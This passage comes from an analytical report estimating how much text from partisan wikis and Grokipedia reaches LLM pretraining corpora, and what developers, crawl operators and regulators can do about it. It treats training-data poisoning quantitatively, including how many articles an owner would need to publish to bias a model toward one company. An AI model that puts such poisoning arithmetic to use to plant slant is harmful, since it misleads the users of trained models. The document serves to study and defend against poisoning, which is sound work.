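Six trillion tokens is a plausible size for the corpus. Dolma 3 drew on about 3.15 billion distinct pages. At 1,000 tokens each, those pages would total about three trillion tokens before its developers repeated the best ones. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, which would reduce the wiki's share to 0.7 parts in a billion.

The 30% for crawling is probably too low for a small wiki. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) examined 5.65 million hosts (roughly, individual websites) in a Common Crawl archive from early 2024. Common Crawl had fetched nearly all the known addresses on most of them, but that leaves out pages the crawler never found. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) defines coverage as $c=M/N$, where $M$ is the number of addresses collected and $N$ the number that exist,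 and notes that $N$ can't be determined from a single crawl. In *Data Scout* (2026), Common Crawl had 97% of the study's hostnames on record but hadn't crawled deeply enough to reach many of the pages the researchers wanted.

Corpora also combine many crawls. If each crawl caught a random 30% of the wiki, ten crawls together would catch

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx97\%$$

If the crawl included every page, the estimate would rise from 37 pages to 122 and from 11,000 tokens to about 37,000. That is more than the smallest dose in the experiment, but only six parts in a billion of the corpus.

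The nearest measurement of extraction is lower than the assumed 90%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that 112.7 billion of 194.9 billion Common Crawl captures, or 58%, yielded at least 500 characters of text. Using 58% would cut the original 37 pages to 24. But the 58% covers every kind of page, including many with little or no text, some of which would fail the length rule anyway. Encyclopedia articles should yield text more often, so 90% remains a reasonable assumption.

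The filter rates are harder to replace because nobody has measured them on a wiki. Ostendorff's study provides a rough check with another filter, GneissWeb, which kept a median of 4% of the pages on hosts that Common Crawl had almost fully crawled. At that rate, a fully crawled wiki of 1,000 pages would have about 40 left. The hosts were of every kind and language, so the share kept from an English encyclopedia could be considerably higher or lower.

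Multiplying the rates also assumes that the quality of a site's pages is unrelated to how thoroughly crawlers cover it. This seems safe, since Ostendorff found almost no relationship between the two (rank correlation −0.08).

A bigger problem is that pages on the same site tend to get similar quality scores. About half the variation in scores was between hosts and not within them. If decisions to keep or drop a page cluster as strongly, one site's pass rate typically differs from the average of 47.1% by about

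$$\sqrt{0.5\times0.471\times(1-0.471)}\approx0.35$$

or 35 percentage points. With the starting values, 78 pages reach the quality classifier. A wiki that it treats badly might keep nine of them, and one that it treats well might keep 64. The figure of 37 is an average over many possible wikis, and a particular wiki could easily end up far from it. Ostendorff didn't test Dolma 3's own classifier, so the size of this spread is a guess.

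### Grokipedia at launch

Grokipedia had 885,279 articles at launch. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, and with the same rates as before, the number of tokens that reach the corpus is

$$885{,}279\times5{,}000\times0.30\times0.90\times0.288\times0.471\approx162\text{ million}$$

or 0.0027% of six trillion. This is an estimate for a corpus newer than Dolma 3 but with similar filters.

The assumed page length is close to a measured average. Law found that a sample of 100,000 Grokipedia pages averaged 3,942 words each. Graf and colleagues treat 225 words as about 300 tokens. At that ratio, the average page is roughly 5,300 tokens, which raises the share only to 0.0028%.

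The crawling rate makes more difference, and here 30% is too high for at least one crawl. Common Crawl lists the 500 domains with the most captures in its December 2025 archive. Grokipedia isn't among them, and the last domain on the list has 77,909 captures. At most 8.8% of the launch articles can therefore have been in that crawl. With this limit and the measured length, the result is

$$77{,}909\times0.90\times0.288\times0.471\times5{,}256\approx50\text{ million tokens}$$

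or no more than 0.0008% of the corpus.

A low rate is unsurprising for a new site with few links. Law counted 8,016 domains linking to Grokipedia, compared with about two million for Wikipedia. Ahrefs' crawler also seems to have found only part of the site. Law reports 737,930 published pages in March 2026, but the site had more than that at launch and over five million by early 2026. A single crawl doesn't capture all of Wikipedia either. The December archive has 4.26 million addresses from all of Wikipedia's language editions combined, while the English edition alone has about seven million articles.

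If later crawls collected every launch article, about 570 million tokens would survive, or 0.0095% of the corpus. The plausible range for the launch version therefore runs from just under the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested to just under their middle rate of 0.01%. By September 2026, Grokipedia had about six million articles. If the newer articles are as long as the older ones, a corpus that included them all could contain nearly four billion Grokipedia tokens, or 0.064%.

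### Why the same percentage means less

These percentages are less alarming than they look beside an experiment in which 0.001% measurably shifted a base model, because all the poison in each of the experiment's training runs favoured one company over one rival. Grokipedia's text covers hundreds of thousands of subjects, and most of it has no bearing on any particular preference.

If Grokipedia's owners wanted 0.001% of the corpus to favour Boeing over Airbus, they would need 60 million surviving tokens, or about 11,400 articles. At the original survival rate of 3.7%, they would have to publish about 312,000 articles making the same case, more than a third of the encyclopedia. If the number of tokens matters rather than their share of the corpus, the lowest dose for the largest model in the experiment was 520,000 tokens. That would take about 100 surviving articles, so they would have to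 publish about 2,700.

Much of Grokipedia isn't slanted either. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 496,058 articles carry a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia and 385,139 don't. Counting only the articles without the notice lowers the estimate from 0.0028% to about 0.0012%, although those articles are probably longer than average. Many of them also cover uncontroversial subjects, such as the Mejia power station.

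A much narrower count includes only the 1,914 articles that lack the notice and cover subjects Wikipedia lists as controversial. About 70 of them would survive, totaling some 370,000 tokens. That is 0.000006% of the corpus, about 1/160 of the lowest tested rate, and it is spread across subjects as different as masculism and media bias. Wikipedia's list leaves out many political biographies, so the amount of slanted text is probably larger, though still likely to be far smaller than the site's total.

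### The share of one subject

For a subject as obscure as the border treaty, the wiki's share of the documents about it may be a better guide to its influence than its share of the whole corpus. Suppose that all 1,000 pages of the invented wiki are about the treaty and that the corpus contains 200 other documents on it. The wiki's share is then

$$\frac{37}{37+200}\approx16\%$$

compared with two parts in a billion of the whole corpus. If the crawler reached every page, the share would be 38%. The 200 is an assumption, because no published count of documents per subject turned up. DFRLab makes a similar argument about the supposed American "biolabs" in Ukraine. It thinks RT's version could have an outsized influence because so few non-Russian outlets covered the story, but it didn't count their articles.

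The 200 competing documents must also have survived crawling and filtering. If they are pages on the open web and suffer the same losses as the wiki, only about seven would reach the corpus, and the wiki's share would be 83%. That is the same as its share before crawling, 1,000 pages out of 1,200. The wiki's share of a subject changes only if the crawler and filters keep a larger or smaller fraction of its pages than of its competitors' pages.

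Counting documents exaggerates the role of the quotations because they are short. If the other 200 documents average 1,000 tokens, they contain 200,000 tokens, and the 11,000 quoted tokens are about 5% of the combined total. The wiki's own prose around the quotations would add to its influence, but that text didn't come from a chatbot.

A real wiki would also cover more than one treaty. If only 20 of its 1,000 pages were about this one, fewer than one would survive on average. The chance that at least one survived would be about 53%, or lower if pages from the same site tend to fail together. One surviving page among 200 others would make up 0.5% of the total.

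Grokipedia usually has one article per subject, so it has little weight on a subject with 200 other documents. It could matter more on a subject with only ten others, and chatbots searching the web also turn to Grokipedia when there are few other sources. If the article survived, it would be 9% of the documents on that subject, but about 34% of the tokens if the other ten averaged 1,000 tokens each. At the starting rates, the chance that it survives is less than 4%.

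These shares don't directly predict how much a model's answers would change. If a model repeated accounts as often as they occurred, a share of 16% would produce the wiki's account in about one answer in six. Real models may need more than 37 examples to learn that account at all, or may learn it more easily because the pages repeat one another.

### Halving and doubling the assumptions

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for the invented wiki. The first value in each cell is for half the starting input, and the second is for double.

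| Input changed | Pages in the corpus | Parts per billion of the corpus | Share of documents on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 1.8 | 16% |
| Number of pages, crawling rate or either filter rate | 18 or 73 | 0.9 or 3.7 | 8% or 27% |
| Extraction rate (45% or the maximum, 100%) | 18 or 41 | 0.9 or 2.0 | 8% or 17% |
| Length of each quotation | 37 | 0.9 or 3.7 | 16% |
| Size of the corpus | 37 | 3.7 or 0.9 | 16% |
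| Other documents on the treaty | 37 | 1.8 | 27% or 8% |

Even if every input were halved or doubled in the wiki's favour and extraction were 100%, the wiki would supply 0.13 parts per million of the corpus, about 1/77 of the lowest tested rate. Dolma 3 repeats its best pages up to seven times, which could narrow the gap further but not close it.

The share of the subject is much less certain, ranging from 0.3% with every input against the wiki to 87% with every input in its favour. The number of competing documents is the least certain input and the easiest to improve, because anyone can search an open corpus for a subject and count the results.

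For Grokipedia, halving or doubling any one input moves the original estimate of 0.0027% to between 0.0014% and 0.0054%. All these values lie between the lowest and middle rates in the experiment.

Mirrors give a page more chances to reach the corpus. Suppose that the invented wiki has one complete mirror, which the crawler samples independently at the same rate. Without deduplication, the expected number of pages doubles to 73. If deduplication then removes every second copy, and both copies of a page pass or fail the filters together, the number left is

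$$1{,}000\times\left[1-(1-0.27)^2\right]\times0.288\times0.471\approx63$$

where 0.27 is the chance that a given copy is both crawled and extracted. Deduplication therefore removes only ten of the 73 pages, because the crawler usually catches one copy and misses the other. With 63 pages, the wiki would have 24% of the documents on the treaty. If the crawler already reached the whole wiki, the mirror would add only about 12 pages to the 122, all of them pages whose text the software failed to extract from the first copy.

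Deduplication could affect Grokipedia more. If it removed every article with the Wikipedia notice, about 44% of the text would remain. But an average similarity of 0.90 in meaning doesn't show how many five-word sequences two articles share, so many lightly reworded copies might stay. Dolma 3's software also keeps the most recently saved version, so it could sometimes discard Wikipedia's article and keep Grokipedia's.

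## What developers, crawl operators and wikis can do

Developers have the most control over whether a wiki's text reaches a model, because they choose the training data. Standard filters don't screen for political slant, so a developer who wants to keep partisan text out has to add a rule for it. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, did this for Russian propaganda and documented the method.

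### How Tilde filtered its training data

Tilde trained TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe two measures against Russian state propaganda and believe nobody had trained a language model this way before.

Bergmanis and colleagues began by applying a blocklist of web addresses to every language. It covers Russian outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted, and the Pravda network. Checking addresses against a list takes very little computing. They call compliance with the sanctions a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. But the EU rules they cite ban broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and it is less clear that training a model on it counts as either.

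A blocklist misses text copied to sites that aren't on it. When Waight and colleagues searched a Chinese corpus for government-scripted text, only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Bergmanis and colleagues likewise still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text after applying their blocklist.

They therefore sorted the Russian documents by subject with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together and treats each set as a topic. With 200 topics, it models the chance of finding word $w$ in document $d$ as

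$$P(w\mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{200}P(w\mid k)\,P(k\mid d)$$

TildeOpen's developers deleted clusters of Russian documents whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The model's corpus has 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, so the deleted text probably came to around 4 billion tokens.

The formula has no term for an author's opinion. An exiled Russian journalist who condemns the invasion of Ukraine uses many of the same words as a state broadcaster who defends it, so the method would tend to delete both. It would also treat an article on the war from Ruwiki, the pro-Russian encyclopedia, much like one from Russian Wikipedia.

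Bergmanis and colleagues accept this loss because of Russian law. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war, and in December 2022 the state widened its ban on "LGBT propaganda". Russian text on these subjects is one-sided because the state punishes other views. The researchers argue that text in the model's other languages comes from places where people can and do disagree.

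To see how the two measures differ, suppose a corpus has 1,000 Russian-language documents on the war, 900 of them slanted, and 1,000 in other languages, 200 of them slanted.

| Measure | Slanted documents left | Other documents left | Slanted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 900 | 55% |
| Blocklist that catches 12% of the slanted Russian documents | 992 | 900 | 52% |
| Topic filter that deletes 95% of the Russian documents | 245 | 805 | 23% |

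The topic filter helps only because the documents in other languages are less slanted. Nine-tenths of the remaining Russian documents are still slanted the same way, and a model may rely on them when it answers in Russian.

It is unknown whether the filtering changed TildeOpen's answers. Training took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, so it wasn't feasible for Bergmanis and colleagues to train a second model without the filters for comparison. They also didn't test TildeOpen for political bias, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. They add that such strict filtering may have removed parts of Russian social and cultural life, such as forum discussions, from the training data.

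### Whose politics the filter imposes

A developer who excludes partisan sources has to decide which ones are partisan, and that decision can build the developer's own politics into the model. Latvia borders Russia and supports Ukraine, but a company in Moscow could use the same filtering software to delete whatever its government calls Western propaganda. Conservapedia's editors already think ChatGPT is biased, so they are unlikely to trust its maker to judge their encyclopedia.

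Even if a developer filters nothing, publishers and governments have already shaped the mix of sources in a web crawl. Neutral news outlets block AI crawlers far more often than partisan ones, and government-controlled outlets supply most of the state-media pages in recent English crawls. Developers therefore have good reason to decide deliberately what to filter, but this doesn't show that any particular blocklist is fair.

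Judging sources by their conduct instead of their politics would be fairer. A developer could exclude sites that invent evidence, hide who runs them or refuse to correct proven errors, and apply those tests equally to Conservapedia, the Marxist-Leninist ProleWiki and Ruwiki. State funding alone wouldn't count against an outlet, because that would exclude the BBC along with RT. Reviewers could rate articles with the site's name removed, and the developer could publish the blocklist with reasons so that outsiders could challenge it. These tests might remove more material from one side than the other, since one side's sites may behave worse.

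Tilde's topic filter doesn't fully meet this standard. If legal suppression of one side justifies deleting a subject, it does so in other languages too. TildeOpen's training data includes 35.6 billion tokens of Turkish and 33.6 billion of Hungarian. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, and in 2021 Hungary passed a law restricting what minors may see about homosexuality. Both restrictions are much milder than Russia's wartime censorship, so lighter treatment of Turkish and Hungarian text may be right, but Bergmanis and colleagues don't make that comparison.

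Excluding text from training also removes knowledge. A moderator might ask a model whether a post repeats a known propaganda story, and a model that wasn't trained on the story may not recognise it. Some evidence supports this worry. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were worse at predicting text from far-right forums, and Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI behaved better after fine-tuning than one trained on ordinary text.

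But a model can learn about propaganda without training on much of it from the original sources. News reports and histories quote propaganda and explain what is wrong with it, and a blocklist of propaganda sites leaves those accounts in the training data. Developers can also fine-tune a model to recognize propaganda, using examples whose instructions label the text as propaganda. Tilde's topic filter is harder to defend because it would delete Russian-language rebuttals along with the propaganda.

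### Less weight instead of exclusion

A developer can keep a wiki but show its pages to the model less often. If the corpus has $n_s$ pages from the wiki on a subject and $n_o$ other documents, and training uses only a fraction $w$ of the wiki's pages, then

$$\text{wiki's share}=\frac{w\,n_s}{w\,n_s+n_o}$$

Using only a quarter of the invented wiki's 37 surviving pages, alongside the 200 competing documents, cuts its share of the documents from 16% to about 4%, but the slant might not fall as far. In the largest base model that Graf and colleagues trained, cutting the highest dose tenfold barely reduced the shift, although both doses repeated the same few exchanges far more than a wiki would.

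Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They haven't tested this, and it would work badly for encyclopedias. Wikipedia lets people edit most articles without an account, so the rule could penalise Wikipedia and spare a partisan wiki that only trusted members can edit.

Keeping each page's web address with its text is another option that takes little extra work. Gao and colleagues found that it helped their models learn, but they didn't test its effect on political slant.

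### Finding republished chatbot text

Developers can easily find some chatbot text by searching for footnotes that name ChatGPT or for links to shared Grok conversations, which Triedman and Mantzarlis counted on Grokipedia. Deleting every page found this way would be a mistake because it would punish only the editors who name their source.

Chatbot text is harder to identify when it isn't labelled. Wikipedia warns its editors that some people's own writing resembles a chatbot's, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

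A watermark would be more reliable. In one well-known design, the chatbot slightly favours a secretly chosen half of its vocabulary, and the choice changes from token to token. Ordinary text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If $n$ of a passage's $T$ tokens come from it, the detector computes

$$z=\frac{n-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

For a 300-token quotation with 65% favoured tokens, $z$ is 5.2, a score that about one in ten million ordinary passages would reach. For a 40-token quotation with the same percentage, $z$ is only 1.9, which a few in every hundred ordinary passages would reach. The test would therefore miss short quotations. It would also miss thoroughly reworded text.

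高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that EU law has required providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. As of August, OpenAI had extended its marking systems to audio and planned to add text later.

Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public must also disclose that AI wrote it. The law exempts personal, non-professional use and text that somebody has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for. The treaty editor is a hobbyist, so they probably wouldn't have to label anything.

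### Tracing an answer to training documents

If a model does give a slanted answer, its developer can search the corpus for the source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, presented a tool for searching trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the steps:

1. Split the model's answer into tokens.
2. From each token that begins a word, find the longest passage that also occurs word for word in the corpus.
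3. Adjust the ends of each match so that it doesn't break a word or include a delimiter.
4. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.

A suffix array makes the second step fast. This index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so each comparison halves the search range. Finding a passage in a corpus of six trillion tokens takes only about $\log_2(6\times10^{12})\approx43$ comparisons.

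For an answer about Celine Dion, the matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Many biographies could contain those words, so neither a match nor a successful completion test identifies the page the model learned them from.

Small changes in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested OLMoTrace on computer code (2026) after renaming variables and functions. The score was the mean reciprocal rank,

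$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the true source in the results for search $i$ of $Q$. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower, because each new name broke up a match.

Framing is harder still to trace. A model that picked up its slant on the treaty from the nationalist wiki might write that the government "sold out the north", a phrase the wiki never used. It might also leave out what the villages gained, which would leave no phrase to search for. Outsiders can search only open corpora, and companies like Anthropic would have to search their own training data.

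### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A developer can also look for a change in slant without knowing its source. It would put the same neutral questions to the old and new models, with web search turned off, and have people rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. New fine-tuning can change a model's tone on every subject, so the developer also needs questions on subjects that the wiki doesn't cover. If $s$ is the average slant, the useful figure is

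$$(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})_{\text{wiki's subjects}}-(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})_{\text{other subjects}}$$

A developer would need about 490 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in slanted answers from 10% to 16% on the wiki's subjects. Asking one question 490 times wouldn't work, because the answers would be too alike. The developer should also test the base models, since fine-tuning can hide a slant.

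A rise still wouldn't prove that the wiki was responsible, because the newer corpus differs in many other ways. To test this, the developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the wiki's pages and one without. That would be very expensive at full scale, but small models would cost far less and could show whether the effect exists.

### What crawl operators could add

Most audits of web corpora have come from outsiders after release. Common Crawl could publish an audit with each crawl, including page counts for known partisan wikis and government-controlled outlets. Its index already records each capture by address, so counting the pages would take little work. Classifying the sites would be contentious, but Common Crawl could leave that to developers by publishing counts for every site.

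Old crawls could also help date chatbot text. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page over time and flagging those where users have added text. Wiki articles change constantly, so flagging every addition would be useless, but the dates would still help, because a passage already on the page in 2021 can't have come from ChatGPT, while five paragraphs added in 2023 might have. If wikis marked their chatbot quotations in the page's code, crawl operators could pass the marks on to developers.

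### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

English Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a stricter rule on AI text on 20 March 2026, after reports of problems with such text had overwhelmed them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may no longer use language models to generate or rewrite article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) lists two exceptions, translation and basic copyediting of an editor's own writing. The earlier rule had banned only using AI to write new articles from scratch, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). German Wikipedia's editors had voted for their own ban in February, by a majority of almost two-thirds.

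These rules probably matter more for later models than anything a small partisan wiki could adopt, because developers rely heavily on Wikipedia. But the rules can't keep out all chatbot influence, since an editor can still ask a chatbot about the treaty and put its account into their own words. German Wikipedia explicitly allows research with AI.

Open editing helps wikis remove unreliable text that gets published. In *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*, Gildersleve (2025) points to Wikipedia's full edit histories and public discussion pages. In the weeks after Grokipedia's launch, Wikipedia's editors updated their article on Donald Trump 185 times, while Grokipedia approved one change to its own.

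A partisan wiki that wants to quote chatbots honestly could print the full question with the answer, name the model and give the date. Conservapedia's page already does much of this. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the latest name of xAI's business, require users to credit Grok when they use its output. A wiki whose owners want to influence later models has little reason to label chatbot text, so these measures mainly prevent careless quoting.

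### Grokipedia's licence

The same terms place Grokipedia under the company's Community License. The version dated 4 November 2025 forbids anyone to use the material to "train, create, or improve" general-purpose AI models, except for permitted fine-tuning of xAI's own models (xAI, 2025). Other developers who obeyed could no longer add Grokipedia's articles directly to their corpora, but xAI could still train Grok on them.

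The ban probably doesn't cover the whole site. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that articles adapted from Wikipedia carry a notice naming the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence, which doesn't let a publisher add restrictions to adapted text. A developer who followed both licences would keep the articles closest to Wikipedia and drop those that Grok wrote more freely. The dropped articles would include nearly all the ones on controversial subjects, so following the terms would also happen to remove much of the slant.

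It isn't clear that xAI could enforce the ban. US courts have refused copyright for works with no human author, so the company might have to rely on contract law. An outside crawler may never have agreed to the contract. EU law allows text mining for any purpose unless the rights holder objects in a machine-readable form. The documented filters for Dolma 3 and FineWeb don't check licences.

### The EU's required summaries

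Outsiders could judge these measures better if they knew which sites a model had trained on. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content. This rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine companies that break it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

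The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what companies must disclose. How useful the template is for tracking a partisan wiki depends on how the developer obtained the wiki's text.

| Origin of the text | Required disclosure | What it would reveal about a wiki |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own crawler | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | Its name, if the wiki is large enough |
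| Common Crawl, if it is a large part of the public data | The dataset's name and a link or description | Nothing directly, though anyone could search the crawls if the developer identified them |
| A model that generated text for the developer | The model's name or a description | Nothing |
| Pages retrieved while answering | None | Nothing |

Most domains are small, so a wiki with tens of thousands of articles would very likely be in the top 10%. Smaller companies can list fewer domains, at most 1,000. The template's synthetic data section covers only text made by or for the developer, so it doesn't include chatbot text that a wiki republishes.

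Companies were slow to comply. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that there were 39 by 7 August, but none listed the domains the company had crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't specify which version. At that point, nobody could tell from the summaries whether a model had trained on Conservapedia.

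A complete list of domains would settle that question for the developer's own crawls, but it wouldn't show how many pages remained after filtering or how often the model was trained on them. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures on the size and composition of datasets. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office can also order corrections, so it could make companies add the missing lists without a change in the law.
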